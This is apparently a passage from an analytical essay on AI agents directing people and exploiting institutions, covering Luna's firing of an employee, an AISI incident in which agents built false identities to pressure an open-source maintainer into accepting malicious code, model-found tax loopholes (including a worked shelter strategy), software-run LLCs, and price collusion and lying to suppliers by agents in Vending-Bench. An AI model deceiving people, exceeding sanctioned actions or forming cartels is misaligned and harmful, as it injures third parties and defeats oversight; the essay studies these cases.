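In August 2026, Luna recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had started on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 but was running on Claude Opus 4.8 by then. Andon Labs described this as the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss had fired a human employee, but the sequence of events makes the decision less independent than that description suggests.

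1. Someone asked Luna whether the shop had basic workplace rules, and Luna wrote an employee handbook. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness after a warning could lead to reduced hours or dismissal.
2. Luna lost track of the handbook. The employee began arriving late almost every day, and Luna excused it.
3. Andon Labs asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a verbal warning, saying that dismissal would be premature because there was no earlier formal step on record.
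4. Andon Labs told Luna that formal conversations with the employee had already taken place. Luna reviewed the record and recommended that the shop part ways with the employee.
5. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried out the dismissal.

The first four steps come from Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*. The Next Web adds that Luna had spent months issuing warnings and arranging extra training. The two accounts are compatible if Luna held those conversations but kept no usable record of them.

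Luna could see when the employee clocked in, and the employee often announced the lateness in advance, so hidden effort does not explain the delay. Once, the employee promised to arrive at 10:45, Luna replied that this was no problem, and the employee clocked in at 11:08. Another time, the employee was working alone on a Sunday and opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna had written the rule that applied, but did not connect it to the lateness until someone asked.

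Luna reacted faster when the breach was immediate. When the employee messaged about leaving the shop during a shift, Luna replied at once that nobody else was working and the employee must come back. It then checked the door camera, saw that the shop was empty and reported the incident to the Board. Here Luna had to connect a message with a picture from the same afternoon, whereas dealing with the lateness required it to remember a policy and count breaches over several weeks.

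Andon Labs also gave the scenario to other models. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) reports that, according to the company, the most advanced ones would have reached the same verdict and weaker ones would have been more hesitant. This suggests that Claude is not the only model willing to recommend dismissal. But Andon Labs had asked Luna to consider whether the employee was "really the right fit", a wording that makes no the likelier answer. If the other models received the same prompts, their answers don't show whether they would have raised the matter themselves.

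Petersson said that a human manager would have fired the employee much earlier. This is only an opinion, since no human manager ran a matching shop, but it fits the record. Luna was lenient for most of the summer because it forgot its policy, not because it had weighed the policy against the employee's circumstances. The leniency is therefore weak evidence of how readily Luna would punish someone if its memory improved.

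### Delegation that designers built in

Luna managed a handful of people, but the dispatch system of a ride-hailing company such as Uber or Lyft, which is a narrow system, directs many thousands. Researchers call this use of software to direct workers algorithmic management. When a passenger requests a ride, the system selects a driver, offers the trip, gives directions, tracks the car by GPS and pays the driver. It raises prices where passengers outnumber cars, which encourages drivers to go there. Passengers rate their drivers, and a driver with a low enough rating can lose access to the app.

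The system can even handle the principal-agent problem without a model of people. Passengers can see how carefully the driver drives, so the company can learn much about the driver's hidden effort from their ratings. Hidden information is harder to deal with, because only the drivers know how little money would persuade them to work another hour on a wet evening, but the company can find a good offer by trying different amounts.

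Suppose it offers three groups of 1,000 drivers different bonuses for staying on the road.

| Bonus | Drivers who stay | Total cost | Cost of each extra driver compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 400 | $2,000 | |
| $10 | 600 | $6,000 | $20 |
| $15 | 650 | $9,750 | $75 |

If each extra driver is worth $30 to the company, the system should choose the $10 bonus. It has then learned a way to get more drivers, and it can repeat the trial whenever it rains. Luna could not have used this method to set the fee for its first painter, because it had only one shop to paint.

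A ride-hailing dispatch system finds workers, makes offers they accept, checks their work and pays them. This is a serious problem for the claim that only language-model agents can get people to act in this way. The system is almost certainly better at its own task than Luna would be, and it affects far more people.

However, people made the deliberate choices behind the ride-hailing app. Designers noticed that car owners could carry passengers, wrote the terms that drivers accept, arranged payment and decided that passengers would rate the service. They built their own understanding of people into the app. The system then learned which prices and which matches between drivers and passengers worked within that arrangement.

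Built-in delegation works badly when workers respond in ways its designers did not anticipate. If drivers near an airport agree to log off together, a ride-hailing system detects a shortage of cars and raises the price, as its designers intended for a real shortage. The system could learn that prices near this airport follow an unusual pattern, but its data may not show that the drivers had an agreement. A language-model agent with access to the drivers' messages could recognise the agreement the first time.

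Luna also depended on people's designs. Andon Labs decided to open a shop, rented the premises, supplied the accounts and acted as employer. Luna still had to decide which work needed people, whom to approach and what to tell them. Its broader knowledge helped with those choices, but the dispatcher was more reliable and had more trials.

### Seeking approval from an organisation

Some work cannot begin until someone with the right role approves it. In open-source software, anyone may read the code and propose changes, but a change becomes part of the project only when a maintainer accepts it. This acceptance is an institutional fact of the "X counts as Y" kind. An agent that wants a change accepted may therefore try to persuade the maintainer instead of solving a technical problem.

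The *Incident Report* of the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models, describes a test in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In the most serious case, which AISI found in July 2026, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer for approval. The maintainer refused. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive anyone.

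AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by one agent, so the 19 are not independent observations. That agent also messaged real people to try to get them to run harmful code. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left.

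To try to win the maintainer's approval, the agent had to identify who could approve the change and recognise that apparent support from other people might influence that decision. A narrow program that searches code for weaknesses could not have tried this. The plan failed because the agent knew enough to choose a social approach and carry it out, but not enough to overcome the distrust of one person who had read the code.

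AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, partly so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity. The public cannot obtain the models in that configuration. AISI had not told the agents to avoid contacting real people, because it did not think models with alignment training needed that instruction. It found no resulting harm outside the test.

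The evidence about willingness is harder to interpret. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that the task had no solution within its intended limits. A nearly impossible task may lead a model to use methods it otherwise wouldn't. But AISI reports that agents sometimes did the same when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended, so the mistake cannot explain all of the behaviour.

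AISI is also not certain when the agent understood it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed the whole situation was a fictional test. Its analysis so far gives a mixed picture. If the agent thought the maintainer was a character in an exercise, its behaviour shows the same social knowledge but less willingness to deceive a real person. AISI saw few events, under very specific conditions, and cannot estimate how often agents would behave this way elsewhere. It plans an independent review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

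The maintainer had the authority to refuse and was attentive enough to use it, which stopped the attempt without any special technology. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. An agent can try to persuade the person in charge of approvals, but that person has a reason to examine the request, unlike a TaskRabbit worker asked to solve a puzzle.

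## Finding loopholes in law

The open-source maintainer could turn the agent down because approving code requires judgement. Many rules leave the person who applies them less choice. A registry clerk who receives a valid form has to file it, and the chain's staff moved the lamp across the city because their returns policy required them to accept it. An agent that knows such rules may get people to act without persuading them.

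### Loopholes, breaches and ordinary planning

The lamp's journey exploited a loophole because it satisfied the text of the returns rule but defeated its purpose. Suppose the rule is that the chain offers free collection of goods bought from its shops, and the purpose is to reassure people who are unsure about buying.

| Kind of action | Example | What happens once the staff know all the facts |
|---|---|---|
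| Ordinary planning | Booking the collection of an unwanted lamp for a day when somebody is at home | They collect it, as the chain intended |
| Breaking the rule | Booking the collection of a lamp bought from a rival | They refuse it |
| Exploiting weak enforcement | Doing the same in a town where drivers never check | They would refuse it, but they rarely learn the facts |
| Using a loophole | Sending a lamp to a friend as a return that nobody can refund | They collect it until the chain rewrites the rule |

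Someone who exploits weak enforcement depends on staying unnoticed, whereas a loophole can survive exposure for as long as the rule keeps its wording.

The security expert Bruce Schneier applies the computing term "hack" to every system of rules. In *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), he defines a hack as something a system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated. He wrote there that hacking is not cheating, but later, in *New Book*, he called it "a cheat—but only sort of".

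Schneier also distinguishes mistakes in a law that somebody can exploit from those that nobody can. A typing error in the American tax law of 2017 classed military death benefits as earned income, and bereaved families received surprise tax bills of $10,000 or more. He calls this a bug but not a vulnerability, because nobody can use it to pay less tax. In Schneier's view, a lobbyist who gets an exemption written into a law on purpose has hacked the lawmaking process, not the tax code.

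He admits that the definition is subjective. A parliament of several hundred people may have no single purpose, and those who benefit from a rule will describe its purpose generously. But an agent can find a profitable reading of a rule without any view of its purpose, though it needs to know the purpose to predict who will object and how soon they will change the rule.

### Section 44(i) and legal zero-days

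Section 44(i) of the Australian Constitution has barred dual citizens from sitting in Parliament since 1901. Whether an Australian is also a citizen of another country depends on that country's law, and people can inherit a citizenship without applying for it or knowing that they have it. In 2017, with no change in the law, people discovered that some members of Parliament were disqualified because they had inherited a citizenship in this way. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) recounts that the discovery forced out the Deputy Prime Minister, threatened the government's majority, cast doubt on many administrative decisions and disrupted government for about 18 months.

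This was closer to a bug than to a loophole in the sense above. Political opponents could exploit it once they knew about it, but nobody gained by satisfying the text of the section. Finding it took knowledge of two bodies of law that few people read together, which a system trained on a lot of text might have.

Sadler and Sherburn call such a flaw a legal zero-day, after the software flaws that attackers find before the maker knows about them. They set five criteria:

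1. It is a new discovery about how a law works, or how several laws interact.
2. It takes effect at once, without a lawsuit or an official's decision.
3. It comes from outside the legal system, so a disruptive new statute does not count.
4. It seriously disrupts government or some other function of society.
5. It takes weeks or months to put right.

The Australian case fits the second criterion loosely, because the High Court still had to rule on several members' eligibility.

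Sadler and Sherburn asked lawyers to build puzzles to test whether language models can find flaws of this kind. Each lawyer chose a piece of legislation they knew well, found a clause that much of the rest depended on, and altered it in a way that looked harmless but stopped the law from working. In one puzzle, the lawyer changed some technical definitions. The new definitions still matched the plain English meaning of the words, but tracing them through the act revealed that conduct it was supposed to prohibit had become legal. The models received both the original and the altered legislation and had to identify serious problems.

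Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the six models, at 10.00% ± 13.50%. A score cannot be negative, so the 95% interval runs from zero to 23.5%. OpenAI's o3 scored 6.67% and the weakest model 1.85%, but the intervals are too wide to rank the models reliably. Sadler and Sherburn say the models did far worse than one would expect of legal experts, though they report no scores for lawyers.

The lawyers made the test easier than real life by cutting long statutes down to the parts that mattered. But accepting only one answer per puzzle made it harder, since a model that found a different flaw got no credit.

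### Tax strategies in Shelter Check

People have a stronger reason to look for loopholes in tax law, and there is a record of those they have found. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) turned 36 known American tax strategies into a dataset called Shelter Check. Most came from the tax authority's public list of abusive transactions. The public descriptions leave out the details a taxpayer would need, so an expert took at least nine hours to reconstruct each strategy.

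In one strategy, a foreigner owns an asset that cost $100 and is now worth $20. The aim is for an American taxpayer to claim the $80 loss while the foreigner keeps property rights worth $20. The foreigner puts the asset into a trust, and after further steps the American receives a power to take over the property in part of that trust. If the American has $80 of gains taxed at 25%, claiming a loss they never suffered saves them $20 in tax.

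For each strategy, the dataset contains the relevant legal texts, the background facts, the goals, the steps and a legal analysis. It also has one altered step that makes the strategy fail. In the example, the altered step gives the power over the trust to the foreigner instead of the American.

Blair-Stanek and colleagues removed one step at a time from a strategy and asked models to fill the gap. In the best results, the models' answers matched the missing step slightly more than half the time. The researchers also gave two older models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, only the legal texts, background and goals, and asked for complete strategies. An expert judged that 11 of o1-preview's 36 strategies and 7 of Claude's would work.

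One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. It uses a common trust fund (a pooled fund that a bank runs for trusts) and a straddle (a pair of financial positions where one gains whatever the other loses). Suppose the taxpayer owns 80% of the fund, and one position has lost $1 million while the other has gained $1 million.

1. The fund sells the losing position, and $800,000 of the loss passes to the taxpayer.
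2. The other participants pay in enough money to reduce the taxpayer's share to 20%.
3. Later in the same tax year, the fund sells the winning position, and only $200,000 of the gain passes to the taxpayer.

The taxpayer reports a net loss of $600,000, although the two positions cancel out. Selling both within one tax year avoids the restrictions that Congress placed on straddles. The other participants take on a net taxable gain of $600,000, so the taxpayer would presumably have to find partners who pay little tax.

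Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions and official documents and found no earlier description of this strategy. They cannot rule out that a private tax plan was in the training data, but think it unlikely, because advisers guard such plans closely. No court has ruled on the strategy, and the prompt already identified the relevant provisions from a body of law that runs to hundreds of thousands of pages. Even so, the model combined familiar parts of the law into a plan that nobody seems to have tried, and a learned lever does not allow this kind of transfer.

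### "Viable" and "correct"

The models were weakest at recognising strategies that fail. Blair-Stanek and colleagues asked whether each strategy was viable and whether it was correct. A *viable* strategy has a "reasonable basis" in the law, so a taxpayer who discloses it may avoid penalties even if it turns out to be wrong. A *correct* strategy would hold up in court. Many real strategies are viable but not correct, and the people who use them hope not to be audited. Such strategies fall between a loophole and the exploitation of weak enforcement.

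| Model | Original strategies called viable | Original strategies called correct | Altered strategies called viable |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 35 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 20 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 of 36 | 31 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 31 of 36 |

An expert would have called none of the altered strategies viable. The three reasoning models (all except Llama) also called none of them correct, but this is not evidence of skill, because Blair-Stanek and colleagues had rewritten the altered steps until those models stopped calling them correct. They did not monitor the answers about viability during this rewriting, so the last column is more informative.

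All four models judged fewer of the original strategies to be correct than to be viable, so they distinguished to some extent between a reasonable basis and the higher standard a court demands. But in early versions of the test they often assumed facts they hadn't been given so that a broken strategy could still reach its goals, which an auditor would have no reason to do. The models seem better at arguing for a strategy than at predicting how a sceptical official would respond to it.

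Without an expert to check its strategies, an agent could give advice that fails about half the time. About 31% of o1-preview's strategies worked. Suppose the agent kept only those that a model like o3 rated viable, and that the model judged them as it judged the original and altered strategies in the table. The agent would keep 97% of the working strategies and 33% of the others, so about 56% of those it kept would work. With Claude Sonnet 4's rates, about 43% would work.

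### A test from 2026

The models in both of these tests are now old. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, ran a more recent test on 72 simulated rule systems. They based 32 of these on real rules that authorities had later amended to close loopholes, and removed those amendments. They then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an openly available model about as old as o3, to score well under the old rules, without telling it to look for loopholes. The model read the rules and the scoring system and wrote a plan, and another language model worked out the plan's result. Each time a plan exploited a loophole, a new rule closed it, so the model had to find another approach.

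The trained model's plans exploited 61% of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed. Without the training on rewards, the same model found 43% to 54%, depending on the prompt. Most of the ability therefore came from what the model had already learned, largely from text, and the training added a modest amount. Liu and colleagues also trained four newer open models in the same way, but only on the 32 systems based on real rules. These models found 46% to 52% of the loopholes in those systems.

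The model may already have known some of the loopholes, since Liu and colleagues took them from news reports, forums and policy documents. In the airline example, the model recommended "hidden city" tickets. If a flight from Boston to Denver through Chicago costs less than a flight to Chicago, a passenger can buy the longer journey and get off at Chicago. The plan also advised carrying only hand luggage, because checked bags go on to Denver. The plan matched nine of the ten real amendments, but experienced travellers have shared this advice for years.

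The results for invented settings are better evidence of transfer. Liu and colleagues planted loopholes in 20 rule systems and then rewrote them as the rules of fictional worlds. The untrained model found 61% of the planted loopholes in the fictional versions by writing many plans. After training directly on the fictional systems, it found only 52%. But the best of several versions saved during training on the real rules alone beat that result by over 15 percentage points, which also puts it above the untrained model. Practice on real rules therefore seems to have improved the search for loopholes in invented ones.

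These figures aren't comparable with the 10% on the legal puzzles, because the simulated rules were simpler than real statutes, the model could make many attempts, and a language model decided which plans matched which loopholes. Its decisions agreed with human judgements on 93 of 100 sampled pairs, though Liu and colleagues warn that it may give too much credit to broad plans. They did not test the leading commercial models, which might do considerably better.

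### Searching a formal model of the law

A system with no knowledge of language can also find tax loopholes. In *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?* (Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles, 2025), a search program rediscovered the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", which multinational companies used from roughly 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax.

The program starts with an American company that owns a patent. It can take three kinds of action: create a subsidiary, license the patent to another company in the group, or transfer ownership of the patent. After each sequence of actions, it calculates

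value of the plan = profit after tax − cost of setting up the companies.

The program expanded 1,000 states in each round of its search. At first it favoured short plans, then it gave increasing weight to profitable ones, up to a third by the last round. Fratrič and colleagues kept the plans that earned revenue in all four of the main countries and ranked them by value. The values fell in steps, which suggested groups of plans that relied on different tax arrangements. The plans would all have been worth about the same if the tax system treated similar businesses alike. Plans in the most profitable group used each of two Dutch tax provisions about 2.9 times on average, compared with at most 0.6 times in the other groups.

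Another program looked for the structure that the best plans shared. It found one in which an Irish company managed from Bermuda licenses the patent to a Dutch company, which licenses it to the others. In the prototype, the American company earns $700 million and the German one $300 million, and each pays 90% of its revenue to the Dutch company as a licence fee. With $100 million of its own, the Dutch company has $1 billion, and it pays $900 million of this to the Irish company as its own 90% fee. This is profitable because the Irish company can largely escape Irish tax by having its managers elsewhere.

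The program didn't need to know what a patent is, or why a government might object. However, people had done most of the work that requires such knowledge:

- They chose a scheme that investigators had already exposed, and the countries and laws that it involved.
- They interpreted each law and translated it into a formal rule, including the difference between a company's registered country and the country of its managers.
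- They decided which three actions were possible, how much revenue each country produced and what counted as success.
- They chose which facts the final program could use to describe the best plans, and recognised the scheme in its output.

Fratrič and colleagues think the main bottleneck is translating law into formal rules. They tried using language models for this, but even the larger ones were not reliable enough. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) reports that GPT-4o struggled to find a known inconsistency in American tax law without help, but gave better answers when an expert pointed it towards the inconsistency.

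The search program is nevertheless a problem for premise 3, the claim that narrow systems learn only links between their outputs and a measured response. The program has a model of an institution, which it can use to work out the result of a plan nobody has tried. It is also more dependable than a language model within the formal rules, because it cannot assume a convenient fact to make a plan succeed. Premise 3 therefore has to allow for narrow systems that people have equipped with a model.

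Language models can still work with a wider range of laws. The program cannot answer a question about Australian citizenship until a lawyer has formalised the relevant law, while a language model can begin from the statute. Schneier assumed in 2021 that people would have to formalise a system's rules before an AI could look for hacks in it, and that ambiguous laws would therefore be safe for some time. Language models have removed that need. The confusion between viable and correct strategies suggests that ambiguity still offers some protection, since a model can read an unclear provision without knowing how a court will interpret it.

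### Why an agent needs someone with legal standing

An agent that has found a loophole usually can't use it itself. The tax strategy with the $100 asset requires a foreigner, a trust and an American taxpayer, and an AI system is none of these. Michalski (2018) explains in *How to Sue a Robot* that the law treats robots as property, which can neither sue nor be sued. An agent therefore has to act through a person or a company, much as Luna hired staff through Andon Labs. For a doubtful tax strategy, that person must sign the return and pay any penalty, so the agent must first persuade them that the strategy is worth the risk.

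The law professor Shawn Bayern argues that American company law already offers a way round this. A limited liability company (LLC) is a legal person that can own property, make contracts and go to court, and its owners, called members, run it under an operating agreement that they largely write themselves. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps:

1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
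2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it does whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC any equipment and intellectual property that the software needs.
4. The founder leaves, so the LLC has no members.

The software's decisions now count as those of a legal person, though the software does not become one. A private agreement creates this institutional fact, which is of the "X counts as Y" kind.

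The main dispute is over the fourth step. Matthew Scherer, who criticises the proposal in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), argues that courts would not let an LLC continue after its last member had left. According to Bayern, Scherer relies partly on definitions such as New York's, which describes an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons". Bayern replies that a definition does not override the operative parts of a statute, and that New York's own statute lets an LLC survive for a time without members. But New York's statute, unlike Virginia's, also sets a default time limit for appointing a new member, so it supports a company temporarily without members more clearly than one permanently without them.

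Bayern also suggests ways to avoid the question. The founder could make two LLCs members of each other and then leave both, so that each is the other's only member. Or the founder could appoint 1,000 scattered strangers as members, require 990 of them to agree to any change, and pay 20 to vote against everything. At most 980 could then vote in favour, so no change would pass and the software would stay in control even though the company had members. Only one state would have to accept such an arrangement, because other states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it was formed.

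Bayern and Scherer disagree about a possible loophole. Scherer objects that the technique may fit the wording of the statutes but defeats the legislators' intent. Bayern answers that company law has accommodated such surprises before. Lawyers once regarded the single-owner company as the product of a loophole, and it is now common. In the terms of the tax tests, Bayern has at least shown that his reading is viable, and a court would have to decide whether it is correct.

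LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts the legal argument but argues that legal entities with no human controllers would greatly increase the dangers of AI. Bayern points out that such a company would still be subject to regulation, and that a state could sue to dissolve it.

Even if Bayern is right, a human being would still have to found the first company that software controls. His later chapter, *In the Company of Robots* (2021), says that any existing natural or legal person can set up such an organisation. This wording seems to let a company that software already controls create others.

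The technique also gives language-model agents no special advantage. It works for any software whose output other people can verify, so a simple pricing algorithm could control an LLC as easily as an agent that knows company law. Bayern notes that the software would need some way to hire a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit can lose by default. The software wouldn't need to know any law for this either, since the founder could put a lawyer on retainer before leaving.

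## Acting on markets with and without knowledge of them

A pricing algorithm that controlled a company would still have to earn money in a market. Setting prices is a social means of doing so, because a seller's profit depends on what customers buy and what rivals charge. Pricing allows the closest comparison between narrow systems and language-model agents, because economists have tested both in almost the same simulated market.

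### A pricing game with two sellers

Suppose two firms sell similar bottled drinks that cost $1 each to make. In every round, both firms set a price at the same time, and each of 100 customers buys one bottle or none. If the firms charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first firm sells this many bottles:

100 × e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1].

The table shows the profits in dollars for two possible prices, with the first firm's profit first.

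| | Firm 2 charges $1.50 | Firm 2 charges $1.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 charges $1.50 | 23.4, 23.4 | 37.4, 13.6 |
| Firm 1 charges $1.90 | 13.6, 37.4 | 33.7, 33.7 |

If the firms compete only once, each does better at $1.50 whatever the other charges. That price is close to the competitive price of about $1.47, at which neither firm can gain by changing its own price alone. A single owner of both firms would charge about $1.92.

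Firms can sustain the higher price when they compete repeatedly. Suppose both firms charge $1.90, and each answers a price cut by charging $1.50 for one round before returning to $1.90. A firm that cuts its price gains 37.4 − 33.7 = $3.70 now and loses 33.7 − 23.4 = $10.30 in the next round. If it values a dollar in the next round at δ dollars today, the cut does not pay when 10.3δ ≥ 3.7, which means δ ≥ 0.36.

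Economists call high prices collusion when a threat of this kind keeps them high. Prices can also be high because the sellers have failed to notice that a cut would be profitable. Collusion is tacit if the sellers never make an agreement, and competition law typically targets only explicit agreements.

### How simple learners reach high prices

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let pairs of Q-learning programs set prices in this market. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. Each entry estimates the total profit, now and later, from taking that action in that situation. In this experiment, the situation is the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices, the table has 15 × 15 = 225 rows and 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries.

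In each round, the program does four things:

1. It finds the row for the previous round's prices.
2. It picks the price with the highest entry or, less and less often as time passes, a random price.
3. It records its profit and the new pair of prices.
4. It updates the entry it has just used.

The update is

new entry = (1 − α) × old entry + α × (profit + δ × best entry in the new row),

where α sets how fast new experience replaces old. Suppose α is 0.15 and δ is 0.9, and both firms have just charged $1.90. The entry for staying at $1.90 is 337, which is what $33.70 a round is worth if it continues forever. The entry for cutting to $1.50 is 340, so the program cuts and earns $37.40. In the new row, the best entry is only 310, because a few rounds of low prices have usually followed such cuts. The entry for cutting becomes 0.85 × 340 + 0.15 × (37.4 + 0.9 × 310) = 336.5, so next time the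 program will stay at $1.90.

The program has no concept of a rival. The other firm's price is only part of a row's label, and the program would learn the same way whatever the label described.

Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0% (the competitive level) to 100% (what a single owner of both firms would earn). Across a wide range of settings for α and for the amount of random choice, the programs reached 70% to 90%. To check that this was collusion, they took settled pairs and forced one program to cut its price for a round. The other program cut its price in reply, for example from $1.78 to about $1.54, and prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lost money overall.

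Two further tests support this interpretation. Programs that could not remember the previous round, and so could not punish anyone, priced close to the competitive level. When Calvano and colleagues lowered δ to 0.35, slightly too low for the one-round threat in the example to work, the profit gain fell to 16%.

### How slow the learning is

Calvano and colleagues counted a pair of programs as settled once neither had changed its preferred action in any row for 100,000 rounds. At mid-range settings, this took 850,000 rounds on average. If the firms changed prices every five minutes, that many rounds would take about eight years, and a real market would be unlikely to stay the same for that long.

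Part of the 850,000 is the waiting period in the definition, and profits started to rise well before the programs settled. A firm could also train its program in a simulated market, where a whole session takes a few seconds of computing. But whoever built the simulation would have to make it resemble the real market, and so would have to supply the knowledge that the program lacks.

The program would also need to adapt to its actual rival. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the time the original training took. Most of the programs' coordination was therefore specific to one partner, but some of what they had learned was still useful with another.

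The results also depend on the settings and on how the programs explore. The profit gain fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. It fell below 60% when one firm entered and left the market at random, and price cuts were then often profitable. In response to work by John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues distinguish in *Algorithmic Collusion* between programs that try prices at random and programs that explore mechanically. They maintain that the random kind learns genuine collusion.

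### Language-model agents in the same market

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, replaced the Q-learning programs with agents based on GPT-4. In each round, an agent received its production cost, up to 100 rounds of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. It was not told the demand formula or that its rival was a computer, and it could not send messages to the rival. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

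Each run lasted only 300 rounds, which would take 25 hours at one price change every five minutes. The Q-learning programs needed about 2,800 times as many rounds to settle. Over the last 50 rounds of each run, prices and profits were consistently above the competitive level.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Fish and colleagues did not require the agents' behaviour to settle. GPT-4 had also already learned from a vast amount of text. That training took far more computation than a few seconds of Q-learning, but it used no rounds in this market, and the same model can act in other markets. Without retraining, the agents also kept prices high when demand varied at random and when one firm had a better product. Similar agents produced comparable results in auctions.

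Small changes to the instructions had a large effect on prices and profits. One version told the agent to explore different strategies but avoid actions that undermine profitability. The other suggested trying risky or aggressive options and said that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. In 21 runs of each, the first version led to much higher prices, sometimes above what a single owner would charge, and to profits close to the maximum. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* used the same pair of instructions for GPT-4o agents in 2025 and labelled them "Collusive" and "Competitive", although neither instructs the agents to collude.

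 The paper, *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), also examines whether further training can reduce collusion.

When Fish and colleagues asked agents with the first instructions whether lower prices usually increase sales, the agents consistently said yes, so a lack of knowledge does not explain the difference. The wording of the instructions seems to have affected which parts of their knowledge the agents used.

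Fish and colleagues found the same pattern in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a much newer model than GPT-4. Prices also stayed high when one agent had the first instructions and its rival had the second. Real firms may differ more than these agents did. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies have nearly identical agents compete, and examines differences such as how patient the agents are. In the example above, a firm with δ below 0.36 would cut its price despite the threat, no matter how patient its rival was.

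### What the agents' stated reasons show

The agents' notes contain 88,419 sentences, and 239 of them mention a price war. Fish and colleagues classified 221 of these as closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 came from agents given the first set of instructions, which led to higher prices.

Fish and colleagues then tested whether such notes affect the agents' prices. They returned to early rounds of finished runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it set the price again. Prices rose by about 5% of the markup that a single owner would charge. Sentences about undercutting the rival lowered prices by about as much. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes each time. This may have affected prices, but it can't easily explain why the two kinds of sentence moved them in opposite directions.

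The evidence that the agents punish price cuts is weaker. With the first instructions, when one firm's price was 10 cents lower in one round, its rival's price was about 1 cent lower in the next. With the second, the rival's price was about 0.2 cents lower. Under the demand formula above, a firm that cut its price from $1.90 to $1.60 for one round would gain about $6.20. If its rival responded proportionally to such a large cut, the firm would then lose about half of this gain with the first instructions and less than a tenth with the second.

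Retaliation that mild would not deter a seller who knew about it. The agents may therefore keep prices high because they expect a price war that would not happen. But Fish and colleagues measured ordinary price movements, and a large cut might provoke a stronger response. Forcing a cut, as Calvano and colleagues did, would be a better test.

Stated reasons are also an unreliable way to detect collusion. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared nine language models in markets with two and three sellers. The most collusive model accurately reported its intention to cooperate, but its reasoning was unfaithful in structure. The model whose reasoning was most faithful in structure also kept prices above the competitive level. A firm that read its agent's reasoning could therefore find it honest even though the agent was overcharging.

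### Negotiating with suppliers and rivals

In these experiments, an agent can only set a price. An agent can do much more in Vending-Bench, a simulated business designed by Andon Labs, the company behind Luna's shop. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, which includes ordering stock and negotiating with suppliers, some of them adversarial. In a competitive version called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email each other.

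In a 2026 test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15 and promised that all three would sell out at a profit. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. A Q-learning program could not first persuade a rival to charge $2.15, though it could also learn to undercut the rival by a cent.

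Other tactics did not involve the agent's own prices. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. It also falsely told a supplier that another distributor had quoted a lower price. These tactics require some understanding of why a firm that depends on one supplier has little choice and why a supplier might respond to a competing offer.

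A model may know about a tactic without using it. In an Arena test against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 initiated price collusion, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less than earlier models did and also performed worse on the benchmark. Opus 4.8 presumably knew what a cartel was, so the difference in collusion more likely reflects willingness than knowledge.

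Knowledge of the law did not reliably prevent collusion either. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but later moved towards similar arrangements, including proposals to set minimum prices or divide up the products.

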